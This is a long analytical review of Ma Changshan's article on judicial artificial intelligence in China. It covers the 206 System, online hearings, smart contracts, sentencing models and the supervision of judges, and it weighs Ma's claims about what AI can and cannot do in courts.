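# Ma Changshan on judicial artificial intelligence: how it reshapes courts and where it stops

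## The article and the Chinese smart courts behind it

Chinese courts began to move their records onto computers in the late 1990s. In the 2010s, many of them added software that checks evidence, finds similar cases and compares draft judgments with earlier ones. Ma Changshan's *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度* (The Reshaping Effects and Limitations of the Judicial AI) examines how such technology changes the work of courts and what it cannot do there. The article appeared in 法学研究 (Chinese Journal of Law) in 2020, issue 4, pages 23–40. An English version appeared under the same English title in Frontiers of Law in China in 2022, volume 17, issue 1, pages 42–66.

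Ma is a legal theorist and a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai. By December 2023 he also edited the university's journal, directed its institute for digital law and was a vice-president of the national association for jurisprudence, according to Jiangxi University of Science and Technology's *Professor Ma Changshan, East China University of Political Science and Law professor* (2023). He had written about law and digital technology before he turned to the courts. In *智能互联网时代的法律变革* (2018) (Legal Change in the Age of the Intelligent Internet), he argued that law made for an industrial society fits an online one badly, and that regulators would increasingly have to write legal rules into program code. In 2019 he described digital rights as a "fourth generation" of human rights. Liu Zhiqiang rejected this claim in *论“数字人权”不构成第四代人权* (2021), arguing that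 the first three generations already cover these rights.

In the 2020 article, Ma argues that AI is moving Chinese justice from "access to justice", the twentieth-century effort to help people reach the courts, towards "visible justice", in which people can see and take part in the process and its data through digital platforms. AI does this by changing how courts hold hearings, apply rules, reach decisions and run their services. But Ma also argues that algorithms reflect the choices of the people who build them and cannot weigh everything that matters in a hard case, so they should assist judges rather than decide cases.

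Ma uses "judicial AI" (司法人工智能) in a wide sense. His first footnote defines it as the application of AI in the justice system on the basis of networked, digital and intelligent technology working together, since the three now support one another. The term therefore covers video hearings and blockchain records of contracts as well as sentencing models trained on past cases. This breadth weakens the argument, because much of what Ma credits to judicial AI, such as filing a lawsuit from a phone, needs little or no machine learning, and its success doesn't show whether a machine can help to judge. The article also predates the courts' use of large language models, AI systems that can read and write legal prose, such as the one Shenzhen's courts later adopted.

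Ma writes that AI can promote 形式正义 but can hardly achieve substantive justice, the right outcome in the particular case. The 2020 English abstract translates 形式正义 as "procedural justice", which usually means fair steps such as notice, a hearing and a chance to answer. The 2022 version translates it literally as "formal justice", meaning that a court applies the same rules in the same way to every case. Ma's argument depends on the literal meaning, because Ma values algorithms for giving the same output for the same input.

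### What a smart court is

A smart court (智慧法院) is a court that handles much of its work online and automates some of its tasks. Smart courts are not a separate branch of the judiciary. In *Towards Smarter and Fairer Justice?*, a review of the Chinese scholarship, Papagianneas (2021) stresses that the name covers very different local projects, only some of which use learning algorithms.

The wish to restrain judges with software is older than the term "smart court". Ji Weidong (2021), in *The Change of Judicial Power in China in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the start of computer-based court reform to a 1999 plan in which the Supreme People's Court (SPC), China's highest court, told courts to computerise their trial records, files and statistics. By Ji's account, courts in Shandong province, including the Zichuan District Court, started to calculate criminal sentences with software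 in 2006. The Zichuan court's president defended the practice by arguing that judges in a rural, mountainous area often lacked professional training and abused their discretion. Ji thought the idea would spread easily in China because the old imperial codes had also tried to fix a penalty for every variant of a crime.

In April 2017 the SPC issued an opinion that called on all courts to speed up building smart courts. Papagianneas finds four aims in it: efficiency, consistency, transparency combined with supervision, and fairness. The SPC wanted programs that record every step of a case, so that superiors can check it live or afterwards, and programs that trace each piece of evidence from its production through cross-examination to authentication. It also wanted litigants to have easier online access to information about their own cases, so the same record would serve both litigants and the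 judge's superiors.

Local courts responded to the call in different ways. Papagianneas (2021), in *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*, compares two. In Yibin, in Sichuan province, the court built a supervision platform after judges had resisted oversight in the name of independent trial. The platform flags types of case that the court has chosen in advance, warns the court above, and can freeze a case until the judge meets the supervision requirements and the court president allows it to proceed. The high court of Jiangxi province built an assistant to reduce judges' workload. It sorts scanned files, suggests laws and similar cases, and produces routine documents at a click. The two courts had nearly opposite motives, but Papagianneas concludes that both systems increased control over judges and left them less discretion. The underlying case studies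 come from people attached to the courts concerned, who had little reason to emphasize such an outcome.

Online services spread faster than either kind of tool. Ma cites an annual report from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, which found that in 2019 97.8 per cent of courts supported online filing, 66.9 per cent online exchange of evidence and 58.2 per cent online hearings. Elsewhere he writes that the country's three thousand and more courts have "basically" achieved remote hearings, but the 58.2 per cent figure does not support this. These percentages are shares of courts offering each service and do not show how many litigants used it.

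### One case in the 206 System

Ma's main example is the 206 System, Shanghai's software for criminal cases. It follows a case from the opening of the police investigation through prosecution and trial to sentence, parole and release. Its advice on evidence comes from past cases. For homicide, the developers distinguished four situations: someone saw the killing, the killer left traces at the scene, other evidence confirms a confession, or the suspect denies everything. They then derived the standards of evidence mainly from 591 homicide cases that Shanghai's courts concluded between 2012 and 2016. Similar guidance exists for 71 common criminal charges.

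When the police have solved a case and want to arrest a suspect, the system lists which key evidence is missing and which items have defects. When the prosecutor prepares to file charges, it shows how often prosecutors charged in similar cases. Once the judge enters a finished draft judgment, a "deviation alert" shows how far the draft departs from judgments in similar cases, both in the same court and in the courts above. The judge may keep the draft, but the system then automatically sends it to the head of the judge's division for discussion.

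The software changes who looks at a decision, though it never makes one. Only a judge who departs from the earlier pattern triggers a referral and has to explain the departure to a superior. Ma took the sequence from a press report of remarks by He Fan, an official in the SPC's office for judicial reform, so it is an official's description of how the system works. Ma doesn't say how often the alert goes off, how often judges then change their drafts, or how often the alert is right.

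### What kind of evidence the article offers

The same is true of most of the facts in the article, which is a conceptual work for which Ma gathered no data. Its 97 notes make the sources easy to trace. Ma relies on Cui Yadong's 2019 book on AI and the modernisation of justice for the construction of the 206 System, and on the Academy's report, the courts' own newspaper and news sites for court services. His account of algorithms comes largely from translated books about technology, including Lawrence Lessig's on code as law and Cathy O'Neil's on the harm that mathematical models can cause. Nine notes cite Luke Dormehl's book on algorithms and the new economy. One of them supports the central sentence of Ma's conclusion, that algorithms may be able to do many jobs in a courtroom but not judging.

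None of this makes the reasoning wrong. A survey of courts would not settle whether a formula can rank competing values, which is a question for argument. But it is an empirical question whether the software has made courts faster or their judgments more uniform, and the reader has mostly the word of court officials and the official press on that.

### The debate before 2020

Ma was not unusual in this. Smart courts and automated justice were the first big subject of Chinese research on digital law, as Song Baozhen and Zhao Qiang recount in *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓（2018-2023）* (2024), and scholars wrote a good deal about them before anyone had studied them closely. For a review published in 2021, Papagianneas searched the main Chinese database of academic papers in November 2019 and kept 55 articles, most of them from 2018 and 2019. Only six contained a case study, a survey or visits to courts. Scholars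 most often cited the 206 System and the Hangzhou Internet Court, which hears internet disputes online, as examples. Papagianneas left out uncited papers and papers under six pages, which may have removed some reports by practitioners, though later, looser searches turned up little of importance. The original search took place more than half a year before Ma's article appeared, so the review describes the debate he entered but doesn't cover how others received him.

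The scholars largely agreed that smart courts would shorten trials, cut costs and help overworked judges. One wrote that "judicial efficiency is judicial justice in a sense". Few asked whether a quicker trial might be a worse one. Papagianneas attributes this to a tendency among scholars in China to see courts more as institutions that carry out central policy than as protectors of individual rights. That interpretation is consistent with how few of them raised the question.

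Scholars disagreed about the Chinese policy goal that like cases be judged alike (同案同判). It appealed to those who wanted predictable law, and at least one of them, Wu, was content to have computers restrict judges' discretion to achieve it. Others held that courts need discretion to be fair in unusual cases. Qian objected that judges restricted in this way would no longer interpret the law and would become one more agency enforcing it.

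Supporters and critics also disagreed about transparency. Supporters argued that if every step of a case leaves a public record, judges will follow procedure and people will trust the result. Critics answered that nobody can inspect a learning algorithm the way they can inspect a court file, and that private companies own much of the code.

One objection from the dispute over fairness applies directly to the 206 System. Cheng argued that to automate the assessment of evidence, a developer must give each kind of evidence a weight and set a threshold for conviction. Officials who know the threshold can then supply exactly the evidence needed to meet it, leaving the judge little choice but to convict. Cheng's argument does not establish whether this happens in Shanghai, but a prompt that lists missing evidence would make it easier.

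An older dispute, about whether machines will replace judges, lay behind these. Li Zheng (2020), in *人工智能与事实认定* (Artificial Intelligence and Fact-Finding), described both sides in the same journal three issues before Ma. One side expects machine judgment to overtake human judgment sooner or later, while the other calls the robot judge a fantasy and says that AI will only ever assist. Li thought the useful question was what machines can do now, and gave an example from fact-finding. A person who is told that A quarrelled with B and that B is dead connects the two through anger. A computer finds only that quarrels and attacks often occur together in its data. That correlation is not enough for a court, which has to give reasons for its verdict.

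Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who directs its research centre on AI governance and law, according to the university's profile *季卫东* (2021), gave the sharpest warning. In Papagianneas's summary of the Chinese debate, Ji and another scholar, Sun, fear that courts pursuing consistency will give algorithms the power to decide. In an English article, Ji explains how this could happen without anyone intending it. Software drafts a judgment, which is officially only a reference text that the judge must check. But the judge has too many cases, each with a legal deadline, and sooner or later relies on the draft. The judge and the software company are then deciding the case together, the line between their powers blurs, and the judge can blame the machine for mistakes. Ji calls the eventual result "algorithmic dictatorship".

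Other scholars dismissed the fear. They replied that nobody designed these systems to replace judges, and that a human must preside because judging human affairs requires values, which computers lack. Papagianneas finds this reply too quick, because technology can reduce a judge's part in a decision without removing the judge, and this seems right. Ji also concludes that AI should only assist judges, so the disagreement is over whether software that the rules call an assistant will remain one when the judge is short of time. In 2019 there was hardly any evidence from inside the courts to settle this. Ma, writing a few months later, still called AI an "assistant" but argued that it was changing the whole conduct of a trial.

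## The case that AI reshapes how courts work

Ma begins with Franz Kafka's parable "Before the Law", in which a man from the country waits all his life at the door of the law and never gets in. Ma takes the parable to show that people go to that door for justice, and that they can walk up to it but seldom get through, let alone see how anyone inside reaches a decision. He blames mostly practical causes: poor transport, high costs, and long and complicated proceedings.

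The access-to-justice movement tried to open the courts to more people. The Italian jurist Mauro Cappelletti described it as three waves: legal aid, then public-interest lawsuits, then settlement outside court. Each wave needed public money and court reform. In Ma's account, the movement stalled when welfare states could no longer pay for it and the reforms reached their institutional limits. He thinks it also used the wrong tools, because it tried to overcome physical distance by physical means.

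Ma argues that digital technology removes distance and makes justice visible in three ways. Shared platforms put filing, hearings, supervision and services in one system, which court staff, litigants and the public can each see in part. Phone apps free hearings from a fixed place and time, so a party can attend a trial or mediation from home. The case itself also becomes data, with its people, property, relationships and procedural steps entered in databases that others can search, count and audit. Ma adds that an algorithm's decision leaves a trail, unlike one made in a judge's head.

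The idea is attractive, but "visible" covers very different things. Visible justice benefits both a litigant who looks up her own file and a court president who looks into a judge's file, though only the litigant resembles Kafka's man. Much of what Ma describes still serves the older goal of access to justice, with better tools. Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China* presents research by Zhiyu Li and Benjamin Chen, who found that court technology gives litigants cheaper ways to settle disputes.

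Ma then describes four effects on the courts. The 2022 English version calls them visualization, codification, modularization and intellectualization. In plainer words, hearings leave the courtroom, rules become code, decisions become models, and services and management go digital. ("Modularization" is a poor translation, since the Chinese word refers to building models.)

### Hearings leave the courtroom

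Ma compares a traditional trial to a play in a theatre, with a fixed stage, roles and time. In an online hearing, the participants join from different places, upload their evidence and argue by video, while software checks their faces and keeps the record. Some courts let the parties take part at different times, whenever each is free. The SPC has since issued general rules, the *人民法院在线诉讼规则* (2021) (Online Litigation Rules of the People's Courts), which give online steps the same legal effect as steps taken in person and forbid courts to impose them on people who have not agreed.

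Ma says that online hearings reverse the panopticon by making observation mutual. The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a ring-shaped prison, which the French philosopher Michel Foucault used to describe power that works through observation. Guards in a central tower can see every prisoner, but the prisoners can't see the guards, so they behave as if someone were always watching. In the old courtroom, the judge's bench stood in the middle and above everyone else, and court staff had to carry evidence from one side to the other. On a screen, nobody sits higher, everybody can look at the same document at once, and the bench becomes a "control node".

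This is plausible for the hearing itself. Fan Chuanming (2024), a legal scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reads the technology in the opposite way in *被敞视的法官* (The Judge under Observation), but still grants that judges lose their raised position online and that the parties can observe them. But court software covers far more than hearings, and Ma's own article contains evidence against the comparison. Soon after the passage on Foucault, he argues for automation by quoting a 2016 essay by Lu Lu on software that breaks the judicial process into exact steps and makes every action in the system "visible to the topmost manager". He doesn't connect this with the prison tower. Later he praises Shanghai's digital scoring of judges' performance and notes that monitoring exposes lateness and untidy dress at hearings, but he describes no way for judges to observe their managers.

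Litigants also do not always gain as much information as the court does. Ma describes a platform for enforcing judgments that combines data on a debtor's marriage, finances, online shopping, credit and social contacts into a profile. This gives the court a good deal more information about the debtor than before without making the court any more transparent to the debtor.

Fan concludes that digital justice has put judges inside the panopticon. Supervisors used to see mainly finished documents, such as requests for instructions or draft judgments, but can now enter the case system at any time. The software intervenes only when a judge strays from preset norms, but the judge always knows that someone may be looking. Reform documents present this supervision as a replacement for layer-by-layer approval. Fan calls the flatter hierarchy an illusion, because court presidents and division heads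 keep their powers and the software brings them closer to each case. Like Ma, Fan argues from theory, policy documents and the courts' own publications, so the article is better at explaining how such supervision could work than at showing how often supervisors look.

The two readings are compatible because Ma is describing the relationship between judges and parties, and Fan the relationship between judges and their superiors. But Ma's general claim that the technology takes power away from the centre does not hold. He partly concedes this in his summary of the four effects, where he writes that judicial power has lost its centre in physical space but may be "re-centralised" (再中心化) at the digital interface. He does not explain this prediction, though his quotation from Lu Lu supplies a reason, which is that whoever manages the platform sees everything on it. In the same summary he reports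 that the police, prosecutors, courts and justice departments, which are meant to check one another, have begun to run as one efficient whole. Ma counts this as a gain, though a defendant might not.

### Rules become code

Ma thinks programs can take over steps where human weakness used to distort the law, because a program applies rules without feelings or fatigue. His most striking example is the Hangzhou Internet Court, which keeps smart contracts on a blockchain. A smart contract is a program that carries out the terms of an agreement when set conditions occur, and a blockchain is a shared record that is very hard to alter. China Daily's *Hangzhou Internet Court launches upgraded version of judicial blockchain* (2019) describes the system the court launched on 24 October 2019 as a closed loop in which the parties sign, the contract executes automatically, and, if someone defaults, the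 system moves on to "smart" filing, trial and enforcement.

On 19 December 2019 the court gave judgment in a case of this type. Ma, citing a news report, calls it the first "smart trial" in China, "without human intervention" and without outside interference. Ma does not say what the dispute was about, who gave the judgment or which steps were automated, so it is safer to treat the case as evidence of an automated route to court than of automated judging.

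A Beijing case from the same autumn is easier to interpret. The parties had settled a dispute through mediation, but one failed to pay the agreed damages. According to Xinhua's *Blockchain helps automate case filing in Chinese court* (2019), one click filed the enforcement case with the Beijing Internet Court, with no forms to fill in. People had already agreed who owed what, so the software only had to detect a missed payment, which a program can do well. Judging whether a debtor had a good reason not to pay would have been much harder to automate.

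Ma is more critical of another invention of the Beijing Internet Court. DeFang explains in *Beijing Internet Court* that the court arranged with telephone companies to send legal notices as pop-up messages that lock the recipient's phone until they are closed. The court had a real problem to solve. Hu Changming (2021) points out in *破解“送达难”困局* (Breaking the Deadlock over Service of Documents) that a civil case cannot go forward until the parties have received its documents, and that a missed delivery can send the case back for retrial. Hu finds electronic delivery cheap and fast, but notes that people still dispute whether it protects the parties' rights.

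Ma calls locking the phone an "associated restriction" (关联限制). Courts used to restrict only the rights relevant to the matter at hand. A phone also holds a person's payments, purchases, messages and private life, so the lock affects rights unrelated to the notice. If closing the message takes a second, the harm is small. The precedent matters more, because the court gained a new power over people's property through a technical design.

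Ma's best argument in this part of the article is that once a court turns a rule into code, whoever controls the code can reinterpret or even rewrite the rule, in addition to the official interpretations and the judges' own. In an invented example, the law gives a defendant "reasonable time" to object. The programmer has to enter a number instead, say ten days, after which the online form closes. The rule is now ten days for everyone who uses the platform, though no legislature or court decided that.

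Ma adds that court authorities and technical experts write most of this code, with few lawyers, scholars or members of the public involved, and that court officials will tend to choose what suits the courts. His point about code doesn't depend on statistics or on his wider doubts about the human choices in the data, because a program requires an exact instruction wherever a rule leaves something open. One can reply that a written instruction is easier to inspect and correct than a judge's habits, which is true if people outside the court can read it.

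### Decisions become models

Ma has the highest hopes for models that learn from past judgments. He starts from an old idea, sometimes called the miracle of aggregation, that when many people estimate something, their errors cancel out in the average because some guess too high and others too low. He knows the standard objection that errors do not cancel when people share a prejudice, but he thinks judicial AI can remove such "systematic errors".

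Ma argues that a single judge, however wise and honest, has only one person's experience, while a model can draw on a huge number of decisions. The 206 System's sentencing model for theft learned from 300,000 theft cases across the country, including all their facts and sentencing factors. The data came from finished judgments in real cases, rather than opinions collected on the spot, as in a vote. The judges who wrote those judgments shared a profession and specialist knowledge, so, he argues, common prejudices would not easily "contaminate" their decisions. The model therefore distils, in his words, the collective wisdom of all the judges who decided those cases.

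A made-up calculation shows what pooling can do. Say that the right sentence for a certain kind of theft is 12 months. Judges' sentences scatter at random around their own average with a standard deviation of 6 months, and all the judges share a bias that makes them 3 months too harsh. Each sentence is then

sentence = 12 + 3 + random error.

If the random errors are independent, their average over n cases has a standard deviation of 6/√n. For 300,000 cases that is 6/548, or about 0.01 months (roughly eight hours). The bias of 3 months does not shrink as cases are added, so the model will recommend very close to 15 months.

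Pooling still helps in this example. A single judge's typical error, combining scatter and bias, is √(6² + 3²), or 6.7 months, while the model's is 3.0. But 100 cases would have been enough to reduce the error to 3.06 months, so the other 299,900 add almost nothing. The size of the database, which impresses Ma, doesn't protect against a mistake that the judges share. A real sentencing model is more complicated than an average because it takes the facts of each case into account, but if judges are too harsh on one kind of defendant, the model will learn to be too harsh on them as well.

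Ma's argument therefore depends on his reason for thinking that past judgments escape shared bias, and that reason does not hold. Legal training may well protect judges from some popular prejudices, but a common background also makes people's judgments more alike, including their mistakes. Judges who studied the same doctrine, follow the same policies and answer to the same performance targets can be expected to err in the same direction. Ma himself says later in the article that "great public anger" once counted as a reason for heavier punishment in China, so the data would reflect a shared bias, or at least a shared pressure.

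One could defend Ma by denying that there is a "right" sentence apart from what judges generally impose, but this gives up the claim to wisdom. The average becomes correct by definition and the 3-month difference disappears, but the model then finds only the judges' usual answer, not a better one.

The usual answer has some value, and Ma's other arguments for models rely on it. He writes that formulas add "computational rationality" to law by turning the choice of court, the claims and the calculation of damages into options that a party can select. He also hopes that their consistency will finally let courts judge like cases alike. A defendant's result would then no longer depend on which judge they get, but it could still be wrong. In the example above, the model gives every thief 15 months, which is 3 months too long. When sentences varied between judges, some thieves would have received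 a fair one, and a defence lawyer could have cited those cases on appeal.

Fan draws a useful distinction between uniformity and coherence. Judgments can agree because judges want to avoid alerts and score well in their assessments, or because they have understood a rule's purpose and applied it to cases that really are alike. Both kinds of agreement may look the same in a database. If judges move towards the model's answer for the first reason, their judgments will become training data, and later versions of the model will be trained on even more uniform judgments.

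### Services and management go digital

Ma supports the fourth effect mainly with figures for 2019. He reports that online filing was nearly universal, and available at all provincial high courts, while online hearings were less common. All high courts, 98.8 per cent of intermediate courts and 96.6 per cent of basic courts published information about cases in which they had suspended enforcement. Litigants contacted judges 73,203 times through the national enforcement website, and judges replied promptly to 85.2 per cent of the messages.

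This is the least controversial of the four effects, and the figures show that the services were widely available. Few of the figures measure use. The number of messages does, and it is small compared with the more than 13 million cases Chinese courts took in as early as 2012, though not all of those reached enforcement. The management side of this effect is the same supervision that complicated the panopticon comparison. Ma welcomes it because it makes sham lawsuits and judgments bought with money or favours easier to discover.

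### From smart courts to digital courts

Four years later the same journal published *论数字法院* (On Digital Courts) by Jia Yu (2024), then president of Shanghai's high court. Jia cites Ma on visible justice and calls the digital court a "reshaping" change (重塑性变革) in how judges handle cases and how their superiors supervise them. But he dates the change later than Ma did. In his account, computerisation and smart courts mostly moved existing work online and left the courts' procedures and methods fundamentally the same. Some systems meant to save judges work gave them more, and hardly anyone used some of the expensive systems.

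Ma had credited those smart courts with an unprecedented transformation. Jia was promoting a new programme, so he had a motive to make the old one look modest. Still, he ran the courts from which Ma drew his main example, and his description should lower confidence that AI had reshaped the courts by 2020.

Shanghai's digital court builds its tools from judges' proposals. A judge notices a recurring mistake and proposes a rule for finding it. The judge's team turns the rule into a model and tests it on past cases, first in one court and then across the city. If the model is accurate enough, it runs inside the case system and issues warnings. One model compares the list of debtors barred from luxury spending with the list of those who have since paid, and reminds the judge to lift the ban for anyone on both. By June 2024, Jia reports, the city's courts had proposed more than 6,000 uses, built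 1,390 models and put more than 320 of them into the case system. These figures don't measure how often the warnings were right.

Many of these models look for contradictions between records, such as two courts awarding compensation for the same loss, rather than pooling the wisdom of judges. Such a contradiction is a mistake whatever most judges think. Jia's method also addresses part of Ma's worry about code, since working judges now propose the rules and help to build the models. Lawyers and the public still have no part in the procedure Jia describes.

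Jia is franker than Ma about supervision. He cites Fan, accepts that judges work under the platform's "gaze", and treats responding to its warnings as part of their daily work. Some warnings also go to court presidents and division heads. When the data showed that clients of certain legal representatives received suspended sentences far more often than usual, the court put those representatives on a watch list, and the system now prompts senior judges to review their cases for signs of corruption. This may be a good way to catch bribery, but it also turns the re-centralisation that Ma mentioned in passing into a deliberate policy.

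Jia insists that the judge remains in charge. He cites a 2022 SPC opinion that bars AI from replacing a judge's decision, however advanced the technology becomes. He writes that even the most developed digital court will offer only "reference answers". He also expects future systems to establish facts, find the law and apply it, so that similar cases have similar outcomes.

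## The case for limits, and who answers for the decision

If software will one day establish the facts and apply the law, as Jia expects, it isn't obvious why it should stop at "reference answers". Ma gives four reasons: algorithms are less objective than they look, cannot weigh justice, miss the politics of a case, and are less precise than courts need. Some of these reasons concern what software could not do in 2020 and others concern what nobody should let it do however good it becomes, but Ma doesn't distinguish between the two.

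### Objectivity and the choice of data

Ma argues that designers always put some bias into a program, in reply to people who trust algorithms, who often say that a program has no bias unless its designer puts one in. He writes that two separate teams of programmers given the same data, equipment and method may well produce programs that give different results. In the 206 System, courts across the country shared the work of charting the rules for each crime. Ma quotes He Fan, the SPC official, as saying that whoever edits such material brings in personal values, scholarly opinions and a view on policy.

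The choice of cases also matters. The 591 homicide cases behind the system's guidance on evidence came from one city and five years. Ma points out that other years or a wider area could have given quite different data, and that there is no neutral formula for weighing later changes in law or policy. Shanghai's separate system for civil and administrative cases started with only 8 of 528 types of dispute. Its developers marked about 120,000 points in just over 5,800 case files. The city's courts received 51,312 traffic-accident disputes in 2016 alone, so the labelled files would have covered only 11 per cent of them even if every file had been a traffic case from that year.

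A sample of 11 per cent can be good enough if developers draw it at random. As with the pooling argument, the database's contents matter more than its size, and Ma doesn't say how the developers chose their files.

Labelling leaves more room for opinion. The software recognised handwriting, stamps and crossed-out text with 92 to 98 per cent accuracy. People had to check its work and decide what ambiguous or regional words meant, and two labellers could read the same sentence differently. Ma is right that no procedure removes this subjectivity entirely. But a court can give the same files to two labellers and count how often they disagree, which is harder to do with the impressions of two judges. His argument refutes the claim that software is perfectly objective, though judges aren't perfectly objective either.

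### Human judges are black boxes too

Ma anticipates the objection that nobody can look inside a judge's head, and that a judge's preferences may be stronger than a program's. He replies that human errors are individual, local and scattered, and that people can reflect on them and correct them. He says an algorithm's error, by contrast, repeats automatically throughout the system. It also looks scientific, and the people it harms may neither know about it nor be able to challenge it. Ma argues for this comparison but offers no evidence for it.

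Suppose 1,000 judges decide 100 cases each and get 5 per cent wrong, a total of 5,000 wrong judgments. A program that gets 3 per cent wrong makes only 3,000. But if all 3,000 concern defendants without a fixed address, those people will lose in every court they go to. The program may be less fair even though it is more accurate, so Ma's reply has some force even against software that makes fewer mistakes than the average judge.

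Ma's contrast between human and algorithmic errors is too sharp, though. Judges who share a bias or a pressure err in the same direction. Algorithmic errors can also be easier to correct, because a developer who finds the fault can repair it for every court at once, while retraining a thousand judges takes years. An auditor can also run the same case through an algorithm twice and change only the defendant's address, which is impossible with a judge, who will remember the first hearing.

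All of this requires someone with access to the program and a reason to look for faults. A defendant who doesn't know software played a part cannot ask for an audit. Ma's reply is therefore a good argument for a right to inspect and challenge the software, but a weaker one for preferring human judges as such.

### Values without a ranking

Ma argues that justice contains conflicting values with no fixed ranking, so judges have to balance them in the circumstances of each case. He doubts that anyone can turn this balancing into a formula. He uses the case of Liao Dan, whose wife had kidney failure, to show how law and sympathy can become entangled. Over four years, Liao used a forged payment stamp to cheat a hospital out of more than 170,000 yuan in fees for her treatment. In December 2012 a Beijing court convicted him of fraud and sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four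 years.

A program could process Liao's case. It could look up the range of sentences for the sum involved, count the wife's illness in his favour and propose the same suspended sentence. Past judgments might show how much weight courts have given to such a motive, but not how much it deserves. But the judge has no ranking either, which is a problem for Ma's argument. If none exists, the judge in Beijing made a choice and did not calculate better than a machine would have. This is a reason to want someone who can answer for the choice, but it does not show that judges have a skill machines lack.

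Ma also argues that software finds correlations, while a just decision requires understanding causes and judging substance. He therefore has to explain two apparent successes, both taken from Cui Yadong's book. In a contest over insurance contracts, a "machine lawyer" was right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 66.3 per cent for 100 London lawyers. In what Ma calls an American test, AI reached the same result as the European Court of Human Rights in 79 per cent of 584 cases.

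The original paper for the European study is *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016). The researchers worked mainly in Britain, and their program did not try any cases. It predicted whether the court had found a violation by counting short sequences of words and clusters of related words in the court's published judgments, with the outcome removed. The researchers used judgments because they had no access to the applications and briefs that the court receives before it decides. They chose equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so tossing a coin would have been right half the time.

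The program was right in 75 per cent of the cases about torture and degrading treatment, 84 per cent of those about fair trial and 78 per cent of those about private and family life. The 79 per cent figure is an average that counts these three rates equally, although the fair-trial group had only 80 cases and the others 250 and 254. Weighted by cases, the average is about 78 per cent. More seriously, the court had written the statements of fact from which the program made its best predictions. Aletras and colleagues acknowledge that the court may have worded the facts to fit the result it wanted.

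The study is thus much weaker evidence for machine judging than Ma believed when he set out to answer it. It is a good example of his point about correlation, since a program that only counted words could often match the court's result without weighing any of the arguments. But the study tested a simple technique from 2016, so it does not show what later systems can do.

### Influences outside the file

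Ma is unusually direct about politics. Besides the "great public anger" that once made punishments heavier, he mentions written instructions from leaders, which can "guide" how a court classifies and decides a case. The official demand that judgments have good legal, political and social effects also leaves much to officials' unwritten views. Not all of these influences appear in the case file, and officials may absorb them into the legal reasoning, so that the judgment looks like an ordinary application of the rules.

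Software has no information about influences such as leaders' instructions. Ma treats this gap as an obstacle to modelling and does not say whether such influences ought to count. But a model trained on past judgments is still affected by them. Suppose a judge adds six months to a sentence because the public is angry, but justifies them in the judgment by the defendant's lack of remorse. The model has no record of the public anger, so it will connect the extra six months with lack of remorse and recommend them for later defendants whom the public has never heard of.

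Better algorithms cannot recover information that nobody recorded. Courts could record outside instructions, but that would be a political reform, and the people who give the instructions may not want it.

### One algorithm or four

Ma lists several problems with precision. Programmers make mistakes or simplify the law, programs produce results that their designers can't explain, and algorithms can't work out why many offenders acted as they did. He also sees a dilemma in China's four levels of court. If all four use one algorithm, they will reach the same result and the higher courts will no longer check the lower ones. If each level uses its own, it is unclear how anyone could ensure that the four are equally good. Similarly, one algorithm for the whole country would ignore regional differences in wealth and culture, while several might make the law less uniform.

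If the algorithm gives the judgments, the dilemma is serious, though less absolute than Ma makes it. An appeal can bring new evidence or a new legal argument, so the higher court's program may receive different input. If judges decide, as Ma recommends, two courts can disagree about the same advice.

The difficulty returns if judges usually follow the advice. Suppose the software gets a case wrong and judges at each level accept its answer four times in five. If the two courts decide independently, the mistake will get through both 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). If the appeal judges did not see the software's answer and overlooked half of such mistakes, it would get through both 40 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.5). An appeal court could reduce the problem by reading the case before it reads the software's recommendation.

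The SPC has since moved towards uniformity. In its work report of 9 March 2026, it describes a single national platform for handling cases, to replace the unconnected systems that local courts had built. The SPC expects the platform, with its common rules and standards, to reduce differences between judgments in similar cases. In eight areas that had tried it for more than six months, the overall rates of appeals and petitions for retrial were better than the national average, which the SPC interprets as a sign that courts there settle disputes more effectively. But it doesn't give the earlier rates for these areas, and people also appeal less when they expect the higher court to agree with the lower one. The platform would make a single judging algorithm easier to introduce, though it is not one itself.

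### What better AI would change

Ma's conclusion opens with the premise that algorithms can extend and refine human knowledge but can hardly create any. That premise is now out of date. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems in mathematics within a few months. These include the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic employee proved with the company's internal models in November 2026. An argument for keeping AI out of judging can therefore no longer start from the claim that AI only rearranges what people already know.

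Several of the other obstacles Ma identifies also concern capability. He argues that nobody can list every situation a single charge covers, such as all the circumstances that make a robbery one "in a dwelling". This was a serious problem for developers who had to extract each element of a case by hand, but it is a smaller one for a large language model, which can read the whole file and compare it with earlier cases. Better tools can also reduce coding errors and the problems caused by ambiguous words.

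Other obstacles would remain however capable the software became. Somebody would still have to choose which past judgments it should imitate, and the case files would still not show the influences that officials kept out of them. Greater intelligence also would not give a program the right to decide how far a wife's illness excuses a fraud. Unlike a mathematical proof, which is correct no matter who finds it, a sentence binds the defendant because a court with the power to impose it has done so.

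Ma comes close to this distinction at the end of the article. He allows that algorithms may one day replace more human decisions and make better ones, but insists that AI will still be an assistant, not an independent judge. If AI does make better decisions, limits on its ability no longer explain why it would remain an assistant. Zhao (2022), in *The possibilities and limits of AI in Chinese judicial judgment*, accepts that AI can carry out legal argument and even judicial judgment, but still wants social relations and legal reason to constrain it. China's procedural laws already provide a legal basis for such a limit, because they give only the courts the power to judge. But a legislature could change those laws, so anyone who wants to keep them must also explain why a person who loses a case is owed a human judge. The best explanation in Ma's article is that people need to be able to question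 a decision and obtain redress, which depends on how courts arrange responsibility.

### Who answers for the decision

Ma's remedies take up only a few sentences. He wants legislators, scholars, lawyers and members of the public to take part in designing court software. He also says people should be able to inspect it, get an explanation of its results and seek redress, and that a human should make the final decision. These are sensible aims, but he doesn't say whether courts must tell a defendant that software compared the draft judgment with others, or whether the explanation should come in time for a lawyer to respond. He also leaves open who is to blame when a judge follows a faulty warning.

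Ma also says that algorithms can "handle" simple cases, without saying whether this includes deciding them. Wang (2022), in *The Possible Space, Inherent Limit and Prospect of Judicial Artificial Intelligence*, similarly proposes leaving simple cases and routine work to AI and difficult cases to human judges. Wang cites Ma's article and largely shares its conclusion. The objections to Ma's four limits therefore apply to a position he shares with other scholars, not just to his article.

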